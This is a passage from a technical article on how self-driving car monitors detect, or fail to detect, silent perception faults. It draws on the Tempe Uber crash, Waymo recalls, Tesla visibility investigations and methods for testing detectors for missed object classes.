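| Reflections create a ghost car | Existence | Sensor physics | Only at onset | Once the ghost is in the model, new reports confirm it |
| Everything is 3 metres too far left | Measurement | Calibration | Never on a straight road | Predictions and reports have the same offset |
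| A knock shifts the rack that holds all the sensors | Measurement | Calibration | Only at onset | Every object jumps, then the model adopts the new positions |
| Boxes are 10% too small | Measurement | Training data | Never for moving vehicles | The wrong distances and speeds fit together |
| Software misreads a stop sign | Identification | Training data | Never | The sign stands still whatever its label |
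| Software labels a crossing pedestrian as a vehicle | Identification | Training data or label set | Always | She keeps leaving the path that the label implies |
| The tracker forgets an object's past when its label changes | Measurement | Tracking rules | Always, while the object moves | The new prediction ignores the object's motion |
| Software treats a pole as harmless | Existence, in effect | Rules on which objects matter | Never | The pole is where the model predicts, and no sensor measures harm |
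| Someone has disguised an object | Existence or identification | Manipulation | Never, if the object stands still | The omission or wrong label is the same in every frame |

A fault can cause prediction errors all day without causing any for the object that matters most. For example, when there is a patch of mud on a camera, cars that cross the view vanish at one edge of the patch and reappear at the other, which causes errors. But two vehicles moving in straight lines at constant speeds will collide only if each stays in the same direction as seen from the other. A car on a collision course can therefore stay hidden behind the mud, causing no errors, until it is close enough to appear larger than the patch.

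Developers can check entries like these by adding the faults to recorded or simulated data and seeing whether the prediction error rises. Jha and colleagues suggested this method for establishing that surprises occur whenever they should, which they called a critical next step. Possenti and colleagues have released 94 routines for adding such faults, 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar, each with four levels of severity. They illustrate how the faults alter real recordings but don't test whether any monitor detects them.

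### The Tempe crash: a discarded signal

The Uber car hit the pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB used the car's recorded data to reconstruct how its software had labelled her and where it had expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
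| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

She was walking across the road the whole time, so these predictions kept failing. At a normal walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved 1.4 metres during the first second for which the software predicted she would stay still. A system that compared her successive positions could have used this clear prediction error. The radar had estimated her speed at the first detection, but when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with no history and no known speed.

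Besides discarding her earlier positions at each change of label, the software followed two other rules that contributed to this result. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. It also assigned no destination to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk, although it could still predict that they would cross if it labelled them as pedestrians continuously, which it never did with her. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software therefore had both an identification fault and faulty tracking rules, but the crash was not a silent fault, because the sensors had detected her for more than five seconds and the tracker had discarded the evidence.

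The car recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip. Its software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but then delayed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared false alarms. The safety driver was looking down at her phone until about a second before impact.

Uber later changed the tracker to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and removed the delay. It then replayed the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. Uber reported that the new version labelled the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The new software included other changes, so the replay doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

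### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, has recalled its software several times. In the United States, a recall means that the manufacturer reports a safety defect to the road safety regulator, NHTSA, and corrects it. For Waymo, which owns its cars, this usually means a software update. The reports are a useful source of real faults, but they cover only those that somebody noticed, usually after a collision, a traffic citation or a near miss, so they are little help in estimating how common silent faults are. In its five reports on poles, barriers, school buses, floods and construction zones, filed between June 2024 and July 2026, Waymo left the field for the cause blank or entered "not reported", so the verdicts have to rest on its descriptions of the defects and events.

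In two of these cases, the car detected the hazard and misjudged it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) describes a car without passengers that hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley in May 2024, while pulling over at low speed. The perception software had given the pole a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. According to Waymo, a collision also required that the pole be in the car's intended path, that the map lack a hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface, and that there be nothing else nearby that the car would avoid. The last condition helps explain how such a fault can survive testing, since in busier surroundings the car would steer clear of the pole for some other reason. Waymo updated the software and maps of all 672 affected cars by 6 June 2024.

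The flood case is similar. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. The flooded section was impassable. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an interim remedy that keeps 3,791 cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding is high. This removes the dangerous input without correcting the misjudgement. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May 2026.

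The school-bus case began as a misjudgement but has become harder to classify. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, but sometimes drove on too early. A software feature that keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles had calculated that the car might be in the bus's way and should move. The feature was not new, but the behaviour appeared only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. A single update can therefore make a list of possible faults out of date, even if it leaves the rule that causes the fault unchanged. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and finished updating all 3,067 cars on 17 November 2025.

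This explanation may not cover every incident. In Atlanta, according to NHTSA, a Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus, crossed in front of it near children getting off, and turned left around it. The stop arm was on the far side of the bus, so the car may not have had it in view at first. The public record doesn't show whether the car missed the signals or misjudged them.

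The incidents also continued after the update. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus, and its software prompted a remote human assistant to check whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant's wrong answer, "No", overrode this warning, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, the NTSB found in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). By then, the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by Waymo cars, Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

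In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is not public and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The inquiry is also meant to establish what caused the later incidents. Apart from the January case in Austin, too little is public to say whether the cars missed the signals, misjudged them or followed bad advice.

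It is also unclear whether a perception fault caused the collisions with gates and chains. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed collisions with such barriers to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded. Chains are thin and hang in mid-air, so the system could plausibly miss them as a class, but the cars may equally have detected them and driven on. Waymo reported 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none with injuries. The last was on 11 December 2024, while Waymo was still distributing the corrected software, and the report doesn't make clear whether that car had it. NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025, citing this recall and the one for the utility pole, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

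The construction-zone recall comes closest to a missed class. In five incidents in Phoenix on 19 April 2026, Waymo cars drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered construction zones. A similar incident had occurred eight days earlier. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that the cars "did not recognize" the signs. If the signs were missing from the cars' world models, the cars made no prediction about them that the next frame could contradict. But the phrase could also mean that the cars detected the signs and failed to understand them. The five incidents in one day also show how a systematic fault can recur across a fleet. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, so if a second car also reports no closure, that adds little evidence that the road is open.

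A month later, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where work was going on. Waymo said the cars might have failed to recognise the construction zone or put more weight on avoiding other hazards. The company restricted freeway driving, and by 29 June 2026 it had updated all its driverless cars. It also introduced operational measures to identify planned construction zones. Advance information about closures is the kind of anchor that a silent fault requires, because it doesn't depend on the car's sensors.

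### Tesla's software in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes the car while a human driver supervises. It relies on cameras, and sun glare, fog and dust can impair their view. A separate function, the degradation detection system, is supposed to detect this and alert the driver, so it has much the same purpose as a prediction-error monitor.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). By March 2026, the count had risen to nine, one of them fatal, and NHTSA (2026) upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed technical investigation. The agency is examining whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software can detect when its vision is poor and warn the driver early enough. According to the agency's filing, as quoted in *Tesla's Full Self Driving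 is on the cusp of a recall*, the system in the crashes reviewed did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras "and/or" did not provide alerts "until immediately before the crash occurred".

The "and/or" leaves it unclear whether the software had any signal that the cameras were impaired. It may have detected the problem but failed to alert the driver in time, or it may not have detected it at all. The second could happen if an object detector produces the same short list of objects from an image washed out by glare as from an image of an empty road, which causes no prediction error unless the system was already tracking something.

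Tesla began work on an update to the detection system after the fatal crash in 2023. The update would have affected only three of the nine crashes, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, as Electrek noted, and then either closes the case or presses for a recall. On that timetable, the decision could come as late as September 2027.

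## Choosing which predictions to compare with the sensors

When the monitor compares lists of objects, a red car that the detector misses causes no prediction error, but the car still reflects light and laser pulses. If the monitor instead predicted the image or the distances that an empty road would produce, the sensor readings would differ from the prediction. Jha and colleagues considered predicting both raw data and detected objects. They expected the object level to work best but left the choice to experiment. A monitor at that level depends on the same detector it is meant to check.

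### One red car at four levels

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour towards a parked red car 40 metres ahead, and its object detector never reports red cars. The system's world model contains an empty road, and the system can use this model to make predictions at four levels.

The lowest level is raw data. The predicted camera image has grey asphalt where the real image has red paint. The lidar readings also differ from the prediction. If the lidar sits 1.8 metres above the road, a beam predicted to reach the asphalt 60 metres away instead hits the red car 0.6 metres above the ground, so the measured distance is 20 metres shorter than predicted.

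One level up, software converts the lidar points into an occupancy grid. The model predicts free squares 40 metres ahead, but the grid marks some of them as occupied. The grid doesn't identify the object, but the system can brake without that information.

At the level of detected objects, both lists are empty, so the error is zero. A second detector can help. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) describes a test that compares how many obstacles two modules report in the area they both cover. If the counts differ, one module has missed an obstacle or reported one that isn't there. The test doesn't detect a fault when both modules miss the same obstacles, such as red cars, because the counts still match.

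The highest level is the planned route. The system plans to continue straight ahead at 50 kilometres per hour and predicts where it will be a tenth of a second later. Its wheel sensors and satellite positioning confirm each prediction until the collision, less than three seconds later, which produces the first error at this level.

The level also matters for other kinds of fault. The table shows where three faults would cause a prediction error on a straight road.

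| Fault | Raw data | Occupied space | Detected objects | Planned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector reports the red car | Error | Error | None | None |
| Software reads a stop sign as a speed-limit sign | Error, if the prediction includes the sign's face | None | None | None |
| Wrong calibration puts everything 3 metres too far left | None | None | None | None |

The misread sign takes up the same space whatever its label, so only a prediction of its appearance can reveal the mistake. The calibration fault goes undetected at every level because the system uses the same wrong settings to make the prediction and to interpret the reading.

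### What the lower levels cost

The preference for objects fits another requirement of the 2020 proposal. Jha and colleagues wanted a model that represents things such as pedestrians directly, so a monitor can apply rules such as not hitting them. Object lists are also short and leave out harmless details such as shadows, road markings and wet patches. A system that predicts pixels has to predict these details correctly or tolerate the errors they cause.

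Lis, Honari and colleagues (2020) measured the size of this problem in *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*. Their software erases a patch of road from a camera image and fills the hole by extending the surrounding surface, to predict how the road would look empty. A second network compares the prediction with the real image. They trained this network on pictures of roads with people, vehicles and signs pasted onto them, and tested it on unfamiliar obstacles.

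In daylight, the full method scored 84.7 for average precision, where 100 means that every obstacle pixel ranks above every road pixel. Simply subtracting the predicted image from the real one scored 15.3. With the threshold low enough to find 95% of obstacle pixels, the full method wrongly flagged 2.3% of road pixels, and subtraction flagged 40.2%. Obstacles typically cover less than 2% of the road, so even the full method flags more road pixels than obstacle pixels. In snow, its score fell to 55.3.

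When Lis and colleagues gave the second network two copies of the real image, leaving it no predicted road to compare, it still scored 81.9. Most of the performance therefore came from the network having learned what obstacles look like, and such a network can also miss some classes of obstacle. Newer methods also flag unusual pixels without assuming what the hazard is. *AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them and found that the approach works on road scenes, though the scenes were synthetic.

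Occupied space is easier to predict because colour and texture no longer matter. In *Safe Perception*, Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022) describe a lidar monitor from Intel that relies mainly on geometry. It starts with the lowest beam and works upwards, treating the surface as road while the slope between neighbouring points stays below 5 degrees. Points well above the road count as obstacles unless they are high enough to drive under. Neural networks may add to these obstacle points but may not remove any of them. The monitor then puts the obstacle points into a grid and looks for conflicts with the object list. Buerkle and colleagues report a missed-object rate below 0.2% and a false-alarm rate below 2%.

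The direction of the comparison determines whether a monitor can reveal a missed car. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) describes an earlier monitor of this type that uses two measures. One is how well the grid supports each object on the list, and the other is how strongly an occupied part of the grid conflicts with the list. Only the conflict measure can reveal a missed car, because the support measure starts from objects already on the list.

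The grid also has to come from a source other than the detector. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that models with shared representations and training data can fail in the same ways. If one neural network produces both the grid and the object list, a gap in its training data could leave a red car out of both. The core of Intel's filter avoids this by using height and slope, which need no training data.

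Height and slope require thresholds, however, and these can remove small or distant objects. Suppose a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically. At 50 metres, about eight beams hit a car 1.5 metres high, but at most one hits a box 15 centimetres high. A filter that ignores single points as noise will ignore the box. At 10 metres, four beams hit the box, but a vehicle carrying the lidar at 50 kilometres per hour will reach it in 0.7 seconds.

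### Learned predictors that absorb the missed object

A system can also learn to predict its next sensor data directly from earlier sensor data. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) traces the use of such prediction errors to detect unexpected changes back to 2006. This method can remove any warning of a faulty detector, even though it doesn't use the detector's object list. The predictor may be wrong in the first frame that contains the red car. By the next frame, the red car is part of the predictor's input, so it would naturally predict that the car will still be there. A perfect video predictor would have almost no error, while the object list used for driving would still lack the car.

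Simply copying the last frame is already a strong predictor. Surazhsky, Elovici and Brafman (2026), in *Persistence Floors*, tested four published world models using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. Copying scored above 0.5 in 28 of 38 combinations of model, environment and scoring method. In an unpublished navigation model of their own, the trained predictor explained 97.94% of the variation, but copying explained 99.62%. They recommend a measure that takes copying as its zero point:

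lift = 1 − (model's squared error ÷ copying's squared error)

The navigation model's squared error was 5.4 times that of copying, so its lift was −4.4. All four published models beat copying on visual data. Without a comparison to copying, a small prediction error is weak evidence that a model has learned how the world changes.

Forecasts of occupied space also rely heavily on the present. In *Write, Evolve, Read* (2026), a learned model that received the true current occupancy scored 50.82 out of 100 for overlap with the true occupancy over the next 1 to 8 seconds. Simply shifting the current grid to account for the car's own motion scored 43.08. *Do Occupancy World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) also found this simple method competitive, although its own learned model did better in ordinary forecasting.

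A learned predictor may make a large error for reasons unrelated to a hazard. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested V-JEPA2, a video model that predicts an internal summary of future frames instead of their pixels. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In some videos the ball stopped at the height of the platform, and in others it kept falling. Stopping is normal on the platform and impossible over the opening, but in both cases the model's average error was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept falling.

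Hristov and colleagues then set an alarm threshold using separate videos. With possible and impossible events weighted equally, the threshold classified 53.9% of the test videos correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It flagged about 69% of the possible events, including every ball that came to rest on the platform. In other tests with a smaller version of the model, repeating a single frame raised the average error, and changing the colours throughout a clip lowered it.

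Averaging can also hide a local error. A car 40 metres away covers about 0.2% of the image from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, so even a large error there barely changes the average for the whole frame. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) compared whole-scene averages with the error only at the place and time of a physically impossible event. For an early version of one model, the two methods disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs of videos. The local method was right in 24 of these and the whole-scene method in 19. Both were wrong in another 60 pairs, so measuring the error in the right place did not make the model reliable. On the road, there is also no one to mark the right place for the monitor.

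Prediction works better when the normal scene hardly varies. *GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) describes a model trained without any examples of a second visiting spacecraft. The test had 20 approaches with an unexpected docked Dragon spacecraft and 25 without one, and a simple threshold classified 98% of them correctly. The mismatch was concentrated on the Dragon, which the model could not predict. The same gap in training data that causes an object detector to miss an unfamiliar object can therefore increase an image predictor's error. However, roads vary far more than docking approaches, and 25 ordinary approaches are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

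For driving, *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (2025) combines three predictors, which cover the appearance of whole frames, the relative motion of pairs of road users, and the paths of individual road users. Only the frame predictor could respond directly to a car that no detector has reported, because the other two follow only detected road users.

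The response to a surprise also matters. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) uses surprise to reject unreliable sensor inputs, which kept simulated cars driving well when the researchers corrupted their sensors. But the same rule could reject a radar that was the only sensor to detect the red car.

### Gaps in the lidar data

An unreported object also changes what the sensors record about its surroundings. If there is traffic behind it, it may hide vehicles that the system is tracking. Even on an empty road, it blocks lidar pulses from reaching the road surface behind it, which leaves a gap in the data called a lidar shadow.

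The length of the shadow depends on the object's height. For a lidar 1.8 metres above the road, an object 1.5 metres high and 20 metres away hides the road behind it out to 120 metres from the sensor. An object 30 centimetres high at the same distance hides the road only out to 24 metres, so its shadow is 4 metres long.

*Shadow-Catcher* (2020) used these gaps to detect fake objects. An attacker can create false lidar points that look like a car, but the road behind them usually remains visible. The method starts from the box the detector draws around an object, so it cannot find an object without one. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau, Demetriou and Lupu, 2022) reversed the procedure, starting from the gaps to find objects the detector had missed.

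Their software searches an area 10 metres wide and 30 metres long in front of the car. It divides a thin layer near the ground into 30-centimetre cubes and groups the cubes that contain no lidar points. It then traces lines from each empty group back to the sensor. If it finds lidar points along these lines that lie outside the boxes of all reported objects, it marks them as an unreported obstacle.

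In 7,480 recorded street scenes, the method matched 98.4% of 10,426 labelled objects to their shadows. The missed objects were near the edge of the search area, so their shadows fell outside it. The false-positive rate was 11.9%, but many of these detections were real objects without labels, such as road dividers and traffic lights. To simulate missed objects, Hau and colleagues deleted labels and tried to locate the objects from their shadows, with an average distance error of 1.8 metres.

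Each scene took 36.5 seconds to process on a desktop computer, but the self-driving car in the earlier example would hit the red car in less than three seconds. Hau and colleagues suggest using the method to analyse recordings until they can make it faster.

### Other drivers as sensors

Drivers brake and swerve for objects that a self-driving car has not detected. *People as Sensors* (2017) proposed treating this behaviour as a sensor reading and tested the idea with people in a driving simulator. If another car stops at a crosswalk, for example, a pedestrian may be in front of it, hidden from the self-driving car.

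*Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (Itkina, Mun and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to several drivers at once and tested it on recordings from a real intersection without traffic lights. The network takes one second of a driver's movements, produces possible occupancy grids for the 20-by-30-metre area ahead of that driver, and gives each grid a probability. It produces more than one grid because the same behaviour can have different causes. For example, a driver moving at a constant speed may be on an open road or in flowing traffic. The software then combines the grids from all visible drivers with the car's own map. The extended method outperformed the 2017 method and an improved version of it.

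The method fills in only the squares that the car's sensors cannot see, and it assumes that the car detects every visible road user. It would therefore not correct the map if the sensors missed a red car in plain view. To do that, it would have to overrule the sensors when they report a square as free, and it would then raise false alarms whenever drivers braked for some other reason.

### The overturned truck in Taiwan

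At 6:35 a.m. on 1 June 2020, a delivery truck overturned on a freeway in Taiwan. Nine minutes later, a Tesla drove into its roof. The Tesla's driver told police that he had set Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, to 110 kilometres per hour and had expected the car to stop for obstacles, according to Taiwan News' *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (2020).

The truck driver was standing 25 to 30 metres in front of the wreck to warn traffic and had to move out of the way. *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck* (Taiwan English News, 2020) reported that smoke rose from the Tesla's tyres only when the car reached the place where the driver had been standing. Even with hard braking on a dry road, a car travelling at the Tesla's speed needs about 60 metres to stop.

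The cause remains uncertain. 4brad's *Tesla Autopilot slams into truck; this one is strange* suggests that the camera software had probably been trained on few trucks lying on their sides. A simulation also suggested that the white truck might have appeared as an overexposed blob. The radar probably received strong reflections, but roadside objects reflect radar too, and a car can't brake for all of them. If this explanation is right, the raw data contained evidence of the truck, and a rule meant to prevent false alarms discarded it. But the car also failed to brake for the truck driver, although detecting pedestrians should have been routine. This made 4brad wonder whether Autopilot was on at all, and Tesla declined to comment.

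Traffic was light, so the surprise that Jha and colleagues expected from vehicles hidden behind the truck may have been weak in this case. The behaviour of other drivers was a better clue. Taiwan News reported that most of them slowed down and changed lanes, and Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020) noted that traffic-camera footage shows one vehicle slowing and driving around the truck. A system that detected such manoeuvres on a road it had classified as clear would have had a reason to slow down.

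### Adding objects that might be there

The second, slower layer in the 2020 proposal can anticipate some of these dangers. It works out which areas the sensors can't see, such as the road behind a truck, and adds a vehicle there with a low probability. Jha and colleagues call these entries "ghosts", but unlike ghost objects from radar reflections, they are added deliberately. The car must then choose a manoeuvre that is safe whether or not the hidden vehicle exists. When the truck moves away, the sensors can detect whether a vehicle is there, and neither result is a surprise because the system has already allowed for both.

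The second layer can also infer from many brake lights ahead that there is some problem, and increase the uncertainty in the model without having to identify the cause. Jha and colleagues point out that both additions only reduce the car's options, so mistakes in this reasoning can't make the model less safe. Such mistakes can still make the car too cautious. Itkina and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that consider only the worst case for every hidden area, which is one reason they estimate what is there from drivers' behaviour.

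A hypothetical vehicle gives the system something to update, but the second layer adds one only where something blocks the view, so it adds none for the missed red car, which is in full view. A red car behind a truck is protected only until the truck moves. The detector then reports nothing in that place, and the system removes the hypothetical vehicle even though a real one is there.

### Objects that no level reveals

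All these methods require a sensor to register the object or its effect on something else. Buerkle and colleagues assume that lidar registers every relevant object in plain view. To support this, they found that more than 99.8% of the relevant objects in a set of recordings from the ride-hailing company Lyft contained more than two lidar points. But the check covers only objects that people had marked in the recordings, so it would miss any object that left no trace there.

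A thin chain across a driveway could be such an object. Lidar beams 0.2 degrees apart are about 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so the chain can hang between two of them. It then reflects no pulses, and because it blocks none, it casts no shadow in the lidar data. If the chain is also too thin or too dark for the camera to capture, a prediction of a clear driveway will match the readings at every level.

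A black car that returns no lidar echo may still be detectable, because it blocks the asphalt behind it and leaves a gap in the echoes. But wet asphalt may also return no echo, so on a rainy night either could cause the gap. An object entirely hidden behind another leaves no trace unless somebody reacts to it.

Software inside a sensor may already have processed the data that a monitor treats as raw. If a radar discards echoes from stationary objects before it sends its data to the car's computer, the monitor has no echoes from those objects to compare with its prediction of an empty road.

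## Testing for missed classes before release

Before release, a developer can show the perception software objects that are known to be there and check whether it reports them, which a car on the road can't do. The developer first lists the classes that the system must not miss, such as red cars, overturned trucks and thin chains. The developer then presents each class many times, with ground truth for every presentation, and counts the misses for each class. Finally, the developer searches for weak classes that nobody put on the list.

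Testers have to count misses separately for each class because an average can hide failures on small classes. Suppose 1% of the cars in a test are red, and the detector misses all of these but only 1% of the others. Its overall miss rate is about 2%, which doesn't reveal that it misses every red car.

### Rendering a known world

Jha and colleagues proposed running this test in simulation. The test program creates a world, such as a street with a red car parked 40 metres ahead, and renders it as sensor data. The perception software builds its world model from this data, as it would on the road. The test program then compares the model with the original world. If the red car is missing from the model, this single scene is enough to expose the blindness.

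The comparison also reveals wrong positions, sizes and labels if the software causes them. It doesn't reveal that vibration has knocked a particular car's camera out of alignment, because the simulated camera is still aligned.

Jha and colleagues thought that a few million simulated miles through representative scenarios, some with added rain or fog, could give reasonable assurance that no systematic faults remain. Systematic faults should turn up often, so this is far fewer miles than test driving would need to show overall safety, which also depends on exceptionally rare events.

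They gave no calculation, but a rough one supports their estimate. Three million miles is about 4.8 million kilometres. A class that appears once every 1.6 million kilometres on average has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in that distance, and one that appears every 100,000 kilometres will appear about 48 times. So the estimate is reasonable for finding a class that the detector always misses, if the simulator shows that class occasionally. It is too low for finding a class that the detector misses one time in a thousand, and no distance is enough if the simulator doesn't contain the class.

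In simulation, testers can also put a red car in every scene instead of waiting for one to appear, so 300 approaches of 100 metres each take 30 kilometres of driving.

### How many trials are enough

It is best to count each approach to an object as one trial, and to record a miss if the object is not in the world model by the time the car must brake. Counting each frame as a trial would exaggerate the evidence, because a systematic fault repeats from frame to frame.

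If a detector misses a class at least half the time, its chance of detecting five objects in five trials is at most (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. Five successes are therefore good evidence that the detector does not miss most of the class.

Smaller miss rates take more trials. If the detector misses a proportion p of the class, the chance of n independent trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

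p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A developer who has seen no miss in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below this value. The last column of the table gives the distance needed to meet that many objects on the road if the class appears once every 100,000 kilometres.

| Trials without a miss | Upper limit on the miss rate | Distance on the road |
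|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 500,000 km |
| 30 | 10% | 3 million km |
| 300 | 1% | 30 million km |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300 million km |

A single miss raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so a limit of 1% takes about 470 trials instead of 300. If the developer retrains the detector after the miss, the count restarts from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different detector. The new trials should also use new objects, in case the retraining only taught the detector to recognise the old ones.

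The formula assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the class. Three hundred approaches to the same red hatchback in sunshine set a limit only for that hatchback in sunshine. Even a fair sample can leave out a small part of the class. If the detector always misses dark red cars at dusk, and these make up one in a thousand red cars, 300 random trials have only a 26% chance of including one. The developer has to specify that combination to test it properly.

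Testing pairs of conditions takes relatively few trials because each trial covers many pairs at once. Nine yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is dark or whether something partly hides the object, produce 144 pairs of values. If the simulator varies all nine independently and evenly, each pair occurs in a quarter of the trials, so 1,200 trials provide about 300 for every pair. Running 300 trials for each of the 512 combinations of all nine attributes would take about 150,000 trials.

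Thinking of a class the system might miss is harder than testing whether the system is totally blind to it. For red cars, five approaches to a real one on a test track would rule out total blindness, without relying on an annotator or a simulator.

### Estimating what nobody has met yet

A developer can't list the classes that nobody has thought of, but can estimate how often the car will meet one. The method, called Good-Turing estimation, comes from Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply it to machine learning. If a log contains n encounters, and f₁ kinds of object appear in it exactly once, then

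chance that the next encounter is with a new kind ≈ f₁/n

Suppose test drivers have logged 10,000 objects, and 40 kinds appear only once. The estimated chance that the next object will be of a kind not yet in the log is 0.4%, or one in 250. To see why, imagine picking one entry at random and treating it as the next object. Its kind will be missing from the rest of the log only if that entry was the sole example, which is true of 40 entries in 10,000.

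How often new kinds of object appear in the log depends on how finely it divides them. A log that only distinguishes vehicles from pedestrians will never show a new kind, while almost every object will be new to one that records colour, model, angle and lighting. Pal and colleagues show how fast the number of kinds can grow, using 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors that two people wore. Dividing the recordings by activity gave 14 kinds, adding sensor tilt gave 44, and adding movement intensity gave 78. With still finer divisions, about 95% of the recordings belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. They calculated this last figure from the observed frequencies, which give a kind that never appeared a probability of zero, so it is not a Good-Turing estimate.

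A division is useful if it separates kinds that the detector treats differently, but nobody knows these kinds in advance. A developer can try several divisions and see how much the estimate changes.

The log also has to come from people or from a sensor system that doesn't miss the same objects as the detector. If it comes from the detector's own output, a detector that can't see red cars never logs one, and the estimate is the same as if red cars didn't exist. The entries must come from the roads where the car will drive, because 10,000 objects logged in Phoenix are a poor guide to what a car will encounter in Norway.

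*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) calculates how many traffic situations a dataset needs before it is likely to include every category. It treats this as a coupon collector's problem and adds an imaginary category with a chosen frequency. For a category that occurs in one situation out of 1,000, the dataset needs 3,000 situations to include it with 95% confidence. To include all of a hundred such categories, it needs about 7,600.

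These methods can show that testing has found only a small share of the hazards. If there are 1,000 kinds of hazard and each occurs once in 100 million kilometres, a fleet will meet one hazard every 100,000 kilometres on average. In 10 million kilometres it will meet about 100 hazards of about 95 kinds, and about 90 of those kinds will appear only once. Correcting every fault the fleet found would reduce the rate of hazards by less than 10%. The Good-Turing estimate puts the chance that the next hazard will be of a new kind at about 90%.

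Under the safety standard ISO 21448, developers repeatedly find hazardous situations and fix them. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) raises the concern that rare hazards may be so numerous that finding a large enough share of them would be unaffordable.

### Labels that leave out the same objects

Tests on real recordings need people to label the objects, and they can miss the same objects as the detector. The scoring program checks for a detection to match each label, so it doesn't count a miss when the object has no label. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 red cars, the annotators labelled 900 of them, and the detector finds exactly those 900. The measured miss rate is zero, although the detector missed 10% of the cars. A detector that found all 1,000 would score worse, because the program would count the 100 unlabelled cars as false alarms.

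Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured how much benchmark labels leave out. They re-annotated images from four collections widely used to train and compare detectors. KITTI and Cityscapes contain street scenes, and COCO and Pascal VOC contain everyday scenes. Annotators marked everything that might belong to a class, and two more rounds of annotators added what was missing. Others drew boxes around the marked objects, and at least 11 people judged the class of each. Experts then searched 600 random images from each collection (500 for Cityscapes) for objects missing from the old or new labels.

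| Collection | Objects missing from the original labels | Objects missing from the new labels | Large, clear objects added, relative to the original number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% | 2.4% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
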